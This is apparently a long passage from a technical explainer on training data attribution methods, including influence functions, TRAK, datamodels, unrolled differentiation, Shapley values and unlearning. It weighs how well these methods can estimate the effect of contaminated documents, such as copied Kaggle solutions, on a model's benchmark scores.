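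The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the lowest point of J every number in its gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. The Hessian, H, is a square table with a row and a column for each parameter. It gives the rate at which each number in the gradient changes as each parameter changes, so it measures how sharply the loss curves. The more sharply the loss curves in some direction, the less a push in that direction moves the lowest point.

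The derivation, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) give it in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, goes like this:

1. Give document k a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1, so that training minimizes J(θ) + (ε/N) ℓₖ(θ). At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = −1 the document is gone.
2. Call the new lowest point θ(ε). The gradient there is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/N) ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.
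3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The result is H × dθ/dε + (1/N) g(doc) = 0, where g(doc) is the gradient of the document's own loss. Therefore dθ/dε = −(1/N) H⁻¹ g(doc).
4. Assume that this rate stays the same all the way to ε = −1. Removing the document then moves the parameters by about (1/N) H⁻¹ g(doc).

What we want is the effect on a query, such as a test item. To get it, we multiply the movement of the parameters by the gradient of the query's loss:

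rise in the query's loss after removal ≈ (1/N) × g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(doc)

The document's gradient gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters, the inverse Hessian converts this into a parameter change, and the query's gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the query's loss. A positive result means the document was lowering that loss.

The mean is about the simplest model to train: it is the value of θ that minimizes the average of ½(x − θ)². If ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14, the gradient for the 14 at θ = 5 is 5 − 14 = −9, and the Hessian is 1. The formula estimates that removing the 14 shifts the mean by −9/10, from 5 to 4.1. The other nine numbers add up to 36, so their mean is 4.0. The estimate is off by 0.1 because it divides by ten when only nine numbers are left.

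The estimate for a query adds a second approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line. If the query is the number 3, its loss is ½(3 − 5)² = 2. Removing the 14 lowers that loss to 0.5, a fall of 1.5. The formula gives a fall of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is too large because the real loss flattens out as the mean gets closer to 3.

### What breaks in a large network

The derivation assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero, but developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, partly to avoid overfitting. In practice, people use the final parameters in the formula anyway.

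The error can be large even for an average. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and stops after one step, halfway to the mean. It ends at 2.5 with all ten numbers and at 2.0 without the 14, so the true shift is −0.5. At 2.5 the gradient for the 14 is −11.5, and the formula gives a shift of −1.15, more than twice the true one. Bae and colleagues found a similar problem in real networks. When they trained for only three passes over partly corrupted data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that sums how closely a document's gradient matches a query's at several saved points in training. Influence functions had done better on fully trained networks.

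A network's loss also has many low points. Basu, Pope and Feizi made this part of their case against the method in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call it a misconception that the method needs a single lowest point. The formula estimates how removing documents would shift the low point the model reached. But a new training run may reach a different one, which the formula can't predict. The loss may also be flat in some directions, and then the Hessian has no inverse. The usual fix, called damping, is to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal.

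The Hessian is also too large to store, let alone invert. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. Grosse and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which breaks the Hessian into manageable pieces, to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Other methods shrink the gradients first. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) multiply each gradient by random matrices to get a much shorter list of numbers, compress that list again, and build an approximate Hessian from the compressed gradients.

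For benchmark contamination, the formula's most awkward omission may be that it ignores when in training the model was trained on a document. Bordt and colleagues found that models can forget test questions they were trained on early, and Kocyigit and Yildirim found that later training can bring back the advantage from contamination. Influence functions can't represent either effect. If a developer trains a model first on web text and then on coding tasks, the formula pools the two datasets and assumes the final parameters are optimal for both.

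These problems left researchers unsure what influence estimates measure. In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues looked for something other than retraining that the estimates might approximate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a more favourable answer. They prove that if training runs long enough, with steps that shrink in the right way, the exact effect of reweighting a document during training approaches the influence formula, apart from a component in the flat directions. In a small network, that component made almost no difference to the predictions. Their proof still assumes that training settles into a low point, but doesn't require a unique lowest point.

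### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues (2022) took a statistical approach. They trained many models on random subsets of the data, recorded how each model did on a query, and fitted a model of the results, called a datamodel, to predict the outcome from the list of examples in the subset. In its simplest form it is a linear regression:

predicted score = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the documents i in the subset

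The weight wᵢ estimates how much document i adds to the score. Since the weights come from real training runs, the method needs no Hessian and makes no assumption about convergence. It also works for any score, including a medal rate. But it requires training a great many models, so it has the same compute problem as the experiments by Feldman and Zhang.

### TRAK

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs far fewer trained models. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, reduces the dimension of the gradients by random projection, and then applies a statistical formula that estimates the effect of leaving out one example. It averages the results over several models to reduce noise.

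The leave-one-out formula divides the influence estimate by one minus a measure of how much the example affects the model's fit to that same example. For the number 14 in our average, that measure is 1/10, so the corrected estimate is 0.9 / (1 − 0.1) = 1.0, exactly the true shift. Park and colleagues usually leave this correction out because it makes little difference in practice.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou et al., 2026) works out how much error each step adds. The leave-one-out formula adds very little. The linear approximation can be wrong by as much as the effect it is meant to estimate, so neither the size of an estimate nor the exact ranking of documents is reliable. But a training example identical to the query still gets a much higher score than an unrelated one, as long as the projection keeps enough dimensions.

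They illustrate this with a simulated model with 200 parameters. For each method, they compare the weaker effects of training examples on themselves (the 5th percentile) with the stronger effects of examples on unrelated queries (the 95th percentile). If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, the two groups are mostly separate.

| Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effect of removal | 1.66 |
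| Linear approximation and leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| With projection to 75% of the original length | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.42 |

The separation fades because projection shrinks the large effects faster than the small ones. If k is the length after projection and d is the number of parameters, an example's effect on itself shrinks in proportion to k/d, while its effect on an unrelated query shrinks only in proportion to √(k/d).

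Large language models need projections that compress gradients far more than these do. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues used LoGRA, an earlier projection method, to keep about one number for every 16,384 in the original gradients. Tong and colleagues' main proofs don't directly show how this affects accuracy, because they cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples. But on GPT-2 small, LoGRA's agreement with retraining, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.31 when it kept one number in 64 to 0.14 when it kept one in 1,024.

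TRAK is best at detecting a training document that is identical to the test item. This is of limited use for contamination, because a developer with the training data can find such a document with a text search. A document that only partly resembles the task, such as the birdsong winner's blog post, is a harder case. Tong and colleagues show that both the effect and the errors shrink as the resemblance weakens, until the effect is no larger than that of an unrelated document.

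### Unrolled differentiation

Training is a long series of small updates, and each one depends on the parameters that the previous one produced. Unrolled differentiation applies the chain rule to the whole series. If the model reads a document at step t, with learning rate η, the part of that update which survives to the end is

(I − ηH at the last step) × … × (I − ηH at step t + 1) × (update at step t)

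Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged when multiplied by it. The formula resembles the one for weight decay that Bordt and colleagues used, except that the curvature of the loss determines how fast the model forgets. With a learning rate of 0.1, about 0.003% of an update is left after 100 steps if the curvature is 1, and about 90% is left if the curvature is 0.01.

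Unrolling doesn't assume that training has converged, and it accounts for when the model read each document. In the example where training stopped after one step, the 14 contributed 0.5 × 14/10 = 0.7 to the final value of 2.5. Subtracting this contribution gives an estimate of 1.8 for training without the 14. The true value is 2.0, and the influence formula gave 1.35.

Exact unrolling takes a lot of memory because it needs the parameters from every training step. As of 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had applied it to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessian as roughly constant within each. They used it on networks with up to 120 million parameters, and it needed only six saved copies of the model (checkpoints). SOURCE can also treat pretraining and later training as separate segments,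 as a case like Grok 4.5 would require. When networks were trained on one dataset and then another, SOURCE predicted the effect of removing data from the first dataset better than influence functions or TRAK did.

A more recent method, MAGIC, calculates the exact derivative for a single training run by keeping the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. It can therefore estimate how this particular model would have turned out without the documents, which is what people usually want to know about a contaminated score. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checked such estimates by retraining from a saved point with the data in the same order. It found that whether they are valid depends on the training recipe, because the method works only if small changes in the data lead to smooth changes in the model.

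### Checking the estimates against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers take many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train several models on each subset. For each query, they average the results of the models trained on the same subset. They predict this average by adding up the method's scores for the documents in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results across subsets. A score of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets correctly, and 0 means that its ranking was no better than chance.

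Li and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained five copies of GPT-2 small on each. The table shows the most accurate version of each method they tested, with its average LDS over 487 queries and the time it took to score them all.

| Method | LDS | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 211 seconds |
| Gradient match without a Hessian | 0.06 | 210 seconds |
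| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |

The last two rows show that most of the score comes from using the Hessian, and that the documents whose representations are most similar to the query's are not generally the ones whose removal matters. Even the best score is well below 1.

One weakness of the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for our purpose is that it compares only ranks. A method that estimates effects of 1, 2 and 3 points when the true effects are 10, 20 and 30 gets a perfect score. This is a serious fault for us because we measure a removal effect in points, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that influence functions with an approximate Hessian often get the size of the change wrong by a large factor.

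The other weakness is that the test removes half of the data, which is very different from removing one notebook. When Bae and colleagues changed the test so that each subset left out only one example, every method scored much lower. Adding up scores for single documents also ignores interactions between them, so it can count near-duplicates several times, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*.

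Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the poor results for single examples come mostly from noise. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, left out one example at a time, and compared the results with estimates from unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero with one training run for each example, but it rose as they averaged over more runs and approached 90% with hundreds. The method estimated the average effect well, but that effect was tiny compared with the random differences between runs.

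Li and colleagues ran a similar check on a language model. They trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text, and then again without each of 50 randomly chosen passages in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. When they removed a passage, they left a gap in its batch so that the other passages stayed in the same order. LoRIF's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA's.

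So the estimates carry some information about how single documents affect a language model, but not much. The conditions were also favourable, because each passage was about 0.1% of the training data. A typical notebook is less than a billionth of a large corpus, so its effect would be much harder to tell from noise.

To test the removal of groups of passages, Li and colleagues returned to the full set of 232,585. For each of ten queries, they removed the passages that LoRIF ranked as most helpful, retrained the model three times, and measured perplexity. They then did the same with the passages ranked lowest. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

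| Passages removed | Change in perplexity, highest-ranked | Change in perplexity, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortened training, which affects perplexity by itself, but it did so equally in both columns, so the difference between them must come from the choice of passages. This is better evidence than the single removals gave that the method can find a set of documents that matters to a query. With only ten queries, though, the experiment is weak evidence about which method is best. For the highest-ranked passages, LoRIF's lead over LoGRA was clear only at 25% removal.

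Nobody has run checks like these on the largest models, because retraining them costs too much. Li and colleagues instead trained OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, for one extra step on the examples that a method ranked highest, then measured how much more likely the query's text became. This tests whether seeing the examples again helps, not whether the model could have done as well without them. The study also covered only fine-tuning data.

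There are other reasons to be cautious about influence estimates. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier studies of pretraining data, including one by Ruis and colleagues on factual and reasoning questions, did not verify that high-scoring documents have the property that matters for the model's behaviour, rather than some other feature in common with the query. In the birdsong competition, a notebook could score highly because it loads sound files in the same way, even if it contributes nothing to the choice of pseudo-labelling. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers reweighted or filtered the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes another common test, which checks whether a method puts documents known to support a fact at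 the top of its ranking. A method can pass that test without predicting what retraining would do.

### From a change in loss to a lost medal

The language-model checks above measure loss, but the outcome on MLE-bench is whether an agent wins a medal after writing thousands of tokens. Loss and medal outcomes can change very differently.

Suppose that the birdsong medal depends on a single token, where the agent starts writing either code for pseudo-labelling, which wins a medal, or code for an ordinary classifier, which doesn't. The agent chooses pseudo-labelling 60% of the time with the notebook in its training data and 20% of the time without it, so removing the notebook raises the loss on the pseudo-labelling token from 0.51 to 1.61. If the agent writes 5,000 tokens and the others are equally likely either way, the average loss rises by only about 0.0002, even though removing the notebook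 eliminates two thirds of the medals.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. Removing the notebook could greatly raise the loss on the winner's exact code while the agent still wins medals with its own code.

In principle, researchers could apply influence functions to the medal rate itself. A small change in the parameters slightly changes the probability of each token, and so of each complete attempt, which means the medal rate changes smoothly even though every attempt either passes or fails. Its gradient is

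the average over attempts of (1 for a medal, 0 otherwise) × (gradient of the attempt's log-probability)

This would replace the query gradient in the influence formula. But estimating it takes many attempts, and each attempt on MLE-bench can last 24 hours. It also gives only the slope at the current medal rate. If a model wins a medal almost every time, that slope is nearly zero, and the formula could estimate almost no effect for a notebook even if removing it completely would lose the model many medals.

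Bae and colleagues ran the closest existing test, using classifiers. They chose 100 test examples that the network had always labelled correctly, removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful, retrained, and counted how many of the 100 the retrained network got wrong. One method, SOURCE, found the important training examples more efficiently than the others. The test measures lost successes, but each success was a single label, and the researchers were looking for data whose removal would cause a failure. In a contamination dispute, the documents are already known, and the question is whether removing them would cause a failure.

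### Who can run these methods

All these methods except datamodels require the model's parameters, because a model's answers alone are not enough to calculate a gradient. Influence functions also need the text of the target documents and training text for estimating the Hessian. Unrolling needs checkpoints saved during training as well. Datamodels use only the scores of newly trained models, but they need the full training set and the means to train many models on parts of it.

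Searching a whole corpus for influential documents takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one high-end GPU to process the 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B (at most 2.3 billion tokens). At that rate, a corpus of 11.2 trillion tokens, like the one for SmolLM3, would take about 350,000 GPU-hours, or two weeks on 1,000 GPUs. A large developer could do this, but most outside researchers could not.

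A contamination dispute usually takes much less work because the suspect documents are already known. The developer has to calculate gradients only for those documents and the benchmark tasks, and can estimate the Hessian from a sample of the corpus. Outsiders can do the same for open models whose developers also publish the data, such as OLMo 3. If the developer released only the parameters, outsiders could still apply the formula to a public notebook and estimate the Hessian from other text, but they wouldn't know whether the notebook had been in the training data. For Grok 4.5, only SpaceXAI and Cursor are known to have both the model and the snapshot. An influence estimate could help them identify the CursorBench tasks that probably gained most from the snapshot, but on the evidence so far they couldn't rely on it to decide how many points to subtract.

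## When many copies exist and no single one matters

A winning Kaggle notebook is rarely the only record of its solution. Other users fork it into public copies they can edit. Bloggers explain the idea, later competitors reuse it, and researchers describe it in papers.

The counterfactual definition is awkward to apply when several documents contain the same solution. Suppose ten documents in the training data contain the birdsong winner's solution. If a developer leaves out one of them, the model can still learn the solution from the other nine, so that document's removal effect is zero and, by the definition, it didn't contaminate the score. The same is true of each of the other nine, so none of the copies counts as contamination, even if the model would have lost most of its medals had the developer left out all ten. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where a result has several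 causes that are each sufficient, so removing any one changes nothing.

### Measuring the effect of one copy

A hypothetical agent, stronger than the one in the earlier birdsong example, wins a medal in 90% of its attempts if the training data contained at least one copy of the solution, and in 30% if it contained none. The number of copies is k.

With two or more copies, the leave-one-out effect of each is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while the effect of removing the whole group is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

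The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the 0.6 between the copies. If the copies were added to the training data one at a time in random order, and each were credited with the resulting rise in the medal rate, the first would get 0.6 and the others nothing. Each of the k copies has a 1/k chance of being first, so its average credit, which is its Shapley value, is 0.6/k.

A fourth answer comes from the method that Zhang and colleagues used for counterfactual memorization, with each model trained on a random quarter of the documents. A copy of the solution then makes a difference only if none of the other k − 1 copies is in the same random quarter. The measured effect is

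0.6 × 0.75^(k−1)

The table also shows the result if each model trains on a random half of the documents, which replaces 0.75 with 0.5.

| Copies | Leave-one-out | Whole group | Shapley value | Random quarter | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

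*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) proves general formulas for three of these columns when the training data is made up of clusters of interchangeable examples. If a cluster of n examples is worth u in total, each example has a leave-one-out effect of zero (unless n = 1), a Shapley value of u/n, and a random-half effect (the Banzhaf value) of u/2^(n−1). *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) derives the same leave-one-out and Shapley results and concludes that an example's value depends on which other examples are present, so no single number can express it.

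The random-subset measure also depends on the experimenter's choice of what share of the documents each model trains on. With two copies, the effect is 0.45 if models train on a quarter of the documents and 0.30 if they train on half. The larger the share, the closer the measure gets to the leave-one-out effect.

In real models, the score rises gradually as copies are added, rather than switching from 0.3 to 0.9 at the first copy. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments with planted test questions, the first four copies added about 3.9 points each to the score of the 774-million-parameter model. Between 36 and 144 copies, each copy added only about 0.03 points, although all the copies together had added almost 47. With that many copies, the effect of any single one is far too small to measure, though not exactly zero.

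### Duplicates in real training data

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their news collection. They counted two articles as near-duplicates if their texts were more than 70% similar after allowing for length. About 38,000 of roughly two million articles had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization scores (correlation −0.39).

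In their clearest example, two of the template-written stock-option notices, one about Digital Realty Trust and one about Abercrombie & Fitch, scored 0.0361 and 0.0356.

Zhang and colleagues saw the low scores as an advantage because they wanted to find rare information that a model could have got from only one document, and to ignore familiar phrases and templates. That makes sense for private information, where the worry is that a model memorized something found nowhere else. But learning a benchmark solution from a hundred websites inflates a model's benchmark score just as much as learning it from one.

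A model can also have memorized a text that has a low score. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, using a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They took 1,000 unique question-answer pairs and another 100 pairs, and made four near-duplicates of each of the 100 by changing one token of the answer at random. They then trained 1,000 versions of the model, each on a random half of the data.

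Training on a unique pair lowered the model's loss on that pair by 1.41 on average. For pairs with near-duplicates, the figure was 0.495, so each seemed to matter about a third as much. But the model had memorized the duplicated pairs better. When the researchers gave it the question alone, its answers to those pairs scored 0.363 for similarity to the training text, on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.070 for unique pairs.

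If the near-duplicates had been perfect substitutes, as in the birdsong example, the effect would have fallen to a sixteenth of 1.41, or about 0.09. It fell much less, probably because training on another version of an answer still made the model somewhat more confident.

Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at how all the training documents affect a text, not only how the text affects itself. For unique pairs, the largest effect was about nine times the second largest. For pairs with near-duplicates, it was only 1.3 times as large. In a collection of small pictures, the same comparison led them to two that look almost identical, with effects of 0.6680 and 0.6681 on the same picture. This could help an auditor notice that a document has copies, but probably only when there are few. With ten perfect copies and random halves, every effect in the birdsong example would be about 0.001, and noise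 would hide the pattern.

### How theories of causation treat the copies

The counterfactual definition of contamination closely resembles the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that one event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other. For cases involving chance, he later required only that the event would have been much less likely without the other. A medal rate that drops from 0.9 to 0.3 meets this condition.

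If ten copies are in the training data, the medals don't depend on any one of them. Lewis set aside such cases of symmetrical overdetermination because he didn't think they could settle much. When two shooters hit a victim at the same moment, for example, people have no clear judgement about which of them caused the death.

Lewis did try to solve a related problem called preemption. In one example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first shoots, and the second, seeing this, holds his fire. The first assassin's action caused the death, but the dictator would have died without it, because the second assassin would have fired. Lewis's solution was to count as a cause anything connected to the result by a chain of events, each depending on the one before. Here, the bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second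 assassin has already decided not to shoot.

Preemption can happen in training data. Developers usually filter out near-identical documents. Suppose a filter keeps the winner's notebook and discards a fork, but would have kept the fork if the notebook had never been online. On Lewis's account, the notebook caused the medals and the fork did not, because the medals depend on the notebook being in the final corpus, which in turn depends on its being online.

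If researchers delete the notebook from the final corpus, the medal rate falls to 0.3. If they delete it from the raw web crawl and rerun the filter, the fork takes its place and the rate stays at 0.9. Researchers who report a removal effect should therefore state whether they deleted the document before or after filtering.

Lawyers have a different answer to overdetermination. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, neither person's act counts as a cause under this test. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for such cases, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was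 enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without that act.

A set containing one copy of the notebook, the rest of the ordinary training data and the training procedure is enough for a medal rate of 0.9, even without the other nine copies. If we remove that one copy, the set is no longer enough. The same argument works for each of the ten copies, so every copy is a cause.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl describe a situation with variables and equations, then ask whether the result would depend on one variable if we held certain others fixed. Their 2005 definition lets us set those others, within limits, to values they did not actually have. We can therefore suppose that the other nine copies are absent, which makes each copy a cause. Halpern's stricter 2015 version requires the other variables to keep their actual values. Under this version, no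 single copy is a cause, but the ten together are, and each copy is part of that cause.

All of these accounts allow that the copies together contributed to the medals. They differ in how they describe each copy, which could matter to a court or to someone who wants payment for their data. To correct a score, an evaluator needs the effect of the whole group, and the formula for the removal effect already covers this because T can be a set of documents. The objection defeats only a version of the definition that tests documents one at a time.

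The NESS test also suggests adding one copy to data that contains none, as injection experiments do, instead of removing one from data that contains nine more. Each copy would then have an effect of 0.6. Adding a document and removing it give the same answer only if the data contains no other copies. Researchers would still have to find every copy, because the experiment must start with a corpus that has none.

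### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values always add up to the effect of the whole group, but leave-one-out effects may not. The leave-one-out effects of the ten copies add up to zero. Suppose instead that a model learns the solution so slowly that it needs all ten copies. Removing any one copy would then lower its medal rate by 0.6, and the leave-one-out effects would add up to 6.0, even though a medal rate can't exceed 1. In both cases, the ten copies are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 0.06.

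But a share of the credit isn't an estimate of what would have happened without the document, and it shrinks as the solution spreads. If an evaluator used Feldman and Zhang's cut-off of 0.15, a single copy of the birdsong solution, with a share of 0.60, would count as contamination. So would each of four copies, with a share of 0.15. If there were five copies, each would have a share of 0.12 and count as clean. The evaluator could add up the shares, but only after working out which documents contain the same solution.

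Low values can also mislead someone deciding what to delete. Brajovic and colleagues removed pictures from a training set in order of estimated Banzhaf value, lowest first. This worked better than random removal for up to about half of the pictures. Beyond that, estimates based on 10,000 trained models did much worse than random removal, although estimates based on only 1,000 stayed slightly better. The researchers attribute this kind of failure to the low values of examples in large clusters. Removing the first few does no harm, but the method can go on to delete the whole cluster, leaving no examples of that kind.

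Shapley values also take a great deal of computation. An exact calculation covers every possible subset of the training data, and even ten documents have 1,024 subsets. Researchers estimate the values from random samples, but each sample normally requires training another model.

### Influence functions that account for overlap

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for overlap to the usual sum of single-document estimates. Let δ be the estimated change in the model's parameters after removing a group of documents, and let K be the Hessian of the query's loss. Their estimate is

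rise in the query's loss ≈ (sum of the separate estimates) + ½ δᵀKδ

The added term contains a contribution from every pair of documents in the group. Where the query's loss curves upwards, a pair's contribution is positive if the two documents push the model in similar directions. If the documents are nearly identical, doubling their number roughly quadruples the term.

The example of the mean shows why this helps. Suppose again that ten numbers have a mean of 5, but two of them are 14. The query is still the number 3, with a loss of ½(3 − 5)² = 2. The standard formula estimates that removing one 14 lowers the loss by 1.8, so removing both should lower it by 3.6. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a square. The estimated shift in the mean from removing both is −1.8, so the added term is ½ × 1.8² = 1.62, and the corrected formula estimates that the loss falls by 1.98.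 The other eight numbers have a mean of 2.75, so the loss actually falls by 1.97.

For contamination, the error usually goes the other way. The loss on a well-learned answer is nearly flat, like a medal rate near 100%, so the standard estimates miss most of the rise in loss that removing all the copies would cause. The added term captures some of that rise.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which was a small image network. They chose groups of similar examples because these are hard for the standard method. The corrected estimates had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six combinations, in one case 0.67 higher than the standard method's. An older correction by Basu and colleagues, which refines the estimated change in the parameters instead, gave unstable results.

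They also used the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples. The model averaged 66.9 over seven tasks when fine-tuned on their selection, compared with 63.0 for a random selection and 57.3 for a selection made with the standard influence method. This suggests that the correction avoids redundant examples in a model of that size. But they didn't retrain the model without a group of documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would correctly estimate the effect of removing one.

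The correction may fail on the documents that a model has memorized best. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) point out in *Integrated Influence* that influence functions give no credit to a training example that the model fits perfectly. Its gradient is zero, so the formula implies that removing it changes nothing. If a model can predict every token of a much-copied notebook with near certainty, every copy has a gradient close to zero. Heo and colleagues calculate δ from the same gradients, so their added term would also be close to zero.

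Yang and colleagues' solution is to start from a version of the training data with uninformative labels, change the labels back to the real ones in small steps, and add up each example's influence along the way. Tailor and colleagues score a set of documents by how much more uncertain the model would be about a test item without that set. To make this practical, they instead measure how much the set would reduce the uncertainty if it were the only training data. They prove that the two measures approximately agree when the data are very noisy. The measures can differ greatly when the documents are exact copies and there is little noise, because one copy reduces uncertainty a lot by itself but adds almost nothing when the model is also trained on the others.

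### Removing the whole group

The most direct remedy is to remove every copy and retrain. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, argue for working with groups because one missing example among billions is unlikely to change a model measurably. Their method starts by dividing the training data into groups that don't overlap, which the user chooses. Choosing them is the hard part for widely copied solutions, because a blog post that reviews the winners of five competitions would belong in five groups.

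Missing a single copy can spoil the result. A search that has a 95% chance of finding each copy has a 60% chance of finding all ten. With 100 copies, the chance of finding them all is below 1%. In the birdsong example, one missed copy keeps the medal rate at 0.9. A real model would usually learn less from one copy than from ten, so missing one would probably make the measured effect too low rather than zero.

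Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show how much the definition of a copy matters. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete 151,598 such passages. They then deleted the passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

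When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact matches from the training data, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. They checked a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with 1,000 passages, and their model could also complete a considerable share of them after the exact copies were removed.

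Liu and colleagues then tried a much stricter rule, deleting any stretch of 50 tokens that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The new models could complete only about 1% of the passages. Many of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the passage. But the stricter rule also deletes unrelated text, since the 151,598 passages contain up to 7 million runs of five tokens, many of which must appear elsewhere.

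Even a strict rule can miss documents that contain the answer only when taken together. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues made up to 2,000 versions of a text of about 250 tokens, replacing about half of the tokens in each with random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original word for word after being fine-tuned on these versions. Similarly, the comments in a forum discussion might together reveal a winning solution that no single comment fully describes.

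Removing a wider group of documents is more likely to remove every copy, but it also removes more general knowledge. Here are invented results for the birdsong competition, where each row's group includes all the documents removed in the row above and more.

| Removed from the training data | Medal rate | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's notebook | 0.90 | 0 |
| All forks of the notebook | 0.90 | 0 |
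| All other documents that describe the winning solution | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Everything about pseudo-labelling | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Everything about classifying sounds | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The first two rows miss the blog posts. The last row removes so much training data that the model can hardly do the task, and nobody would count a textbook on sound classification as contamination. Researchers who try to make a model unlearn a fact similarly have to choose which related facts to remove with it.

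For an old competition, it makes sense to allow knowledge that the human entrants could have had, which includes pseudo-labelling and sound classification but not the winner's solution. The third row fits this choice and gives an effect of 0.60. Some documents are still hard to classify, because a later notebook about whale calls might use the winner's method without mentioning birds. If including such notebooks raised the effect only to 0.62, the choice would hardly matter, but if it raised the effect to 0.70, an evaluator should report both figures and list what each group contained.

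## Unlearning a result instead of retraining without it

Deleting every copy of a solution and retraining takes a full training run for each disputed result. With unlearning, developers instead give the finished model a short round of extra training, meant to make it behave as if certain documents or facts had not been in its training data. In the birdsong case, they would edit one copy of the model this way, enter it in the old competition and count its medals.

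After unlearning, a model should behave exactly like one retrained without the target documents. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call the retrained model the oracle and distinguish two goals of unlearning. In privacy work, the goal is to match a model trained on exactly the data that remains after someone's records are removed. In safety work, the goal is to remove a capability, and the examples used to do this need not come from the training data. The counterfactual definition of contamination needs the privacy version because it concerns particular documents. But many unlearning methods for language models come from safety work, where it is acceptable for the model to be worse at the unwanted task than the oracle would be.

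Most methods minimize a sum of two terms:

unlearning loss = forgetting term + λ × retention term

The forgetting term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, which contains examples of what it should lose. The retention term falls as the model gets better on ordinary examples, and λ sets its weight. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the forgetting term is the usual training loss with a minus sign in front, so training raises the loss on the forget set.

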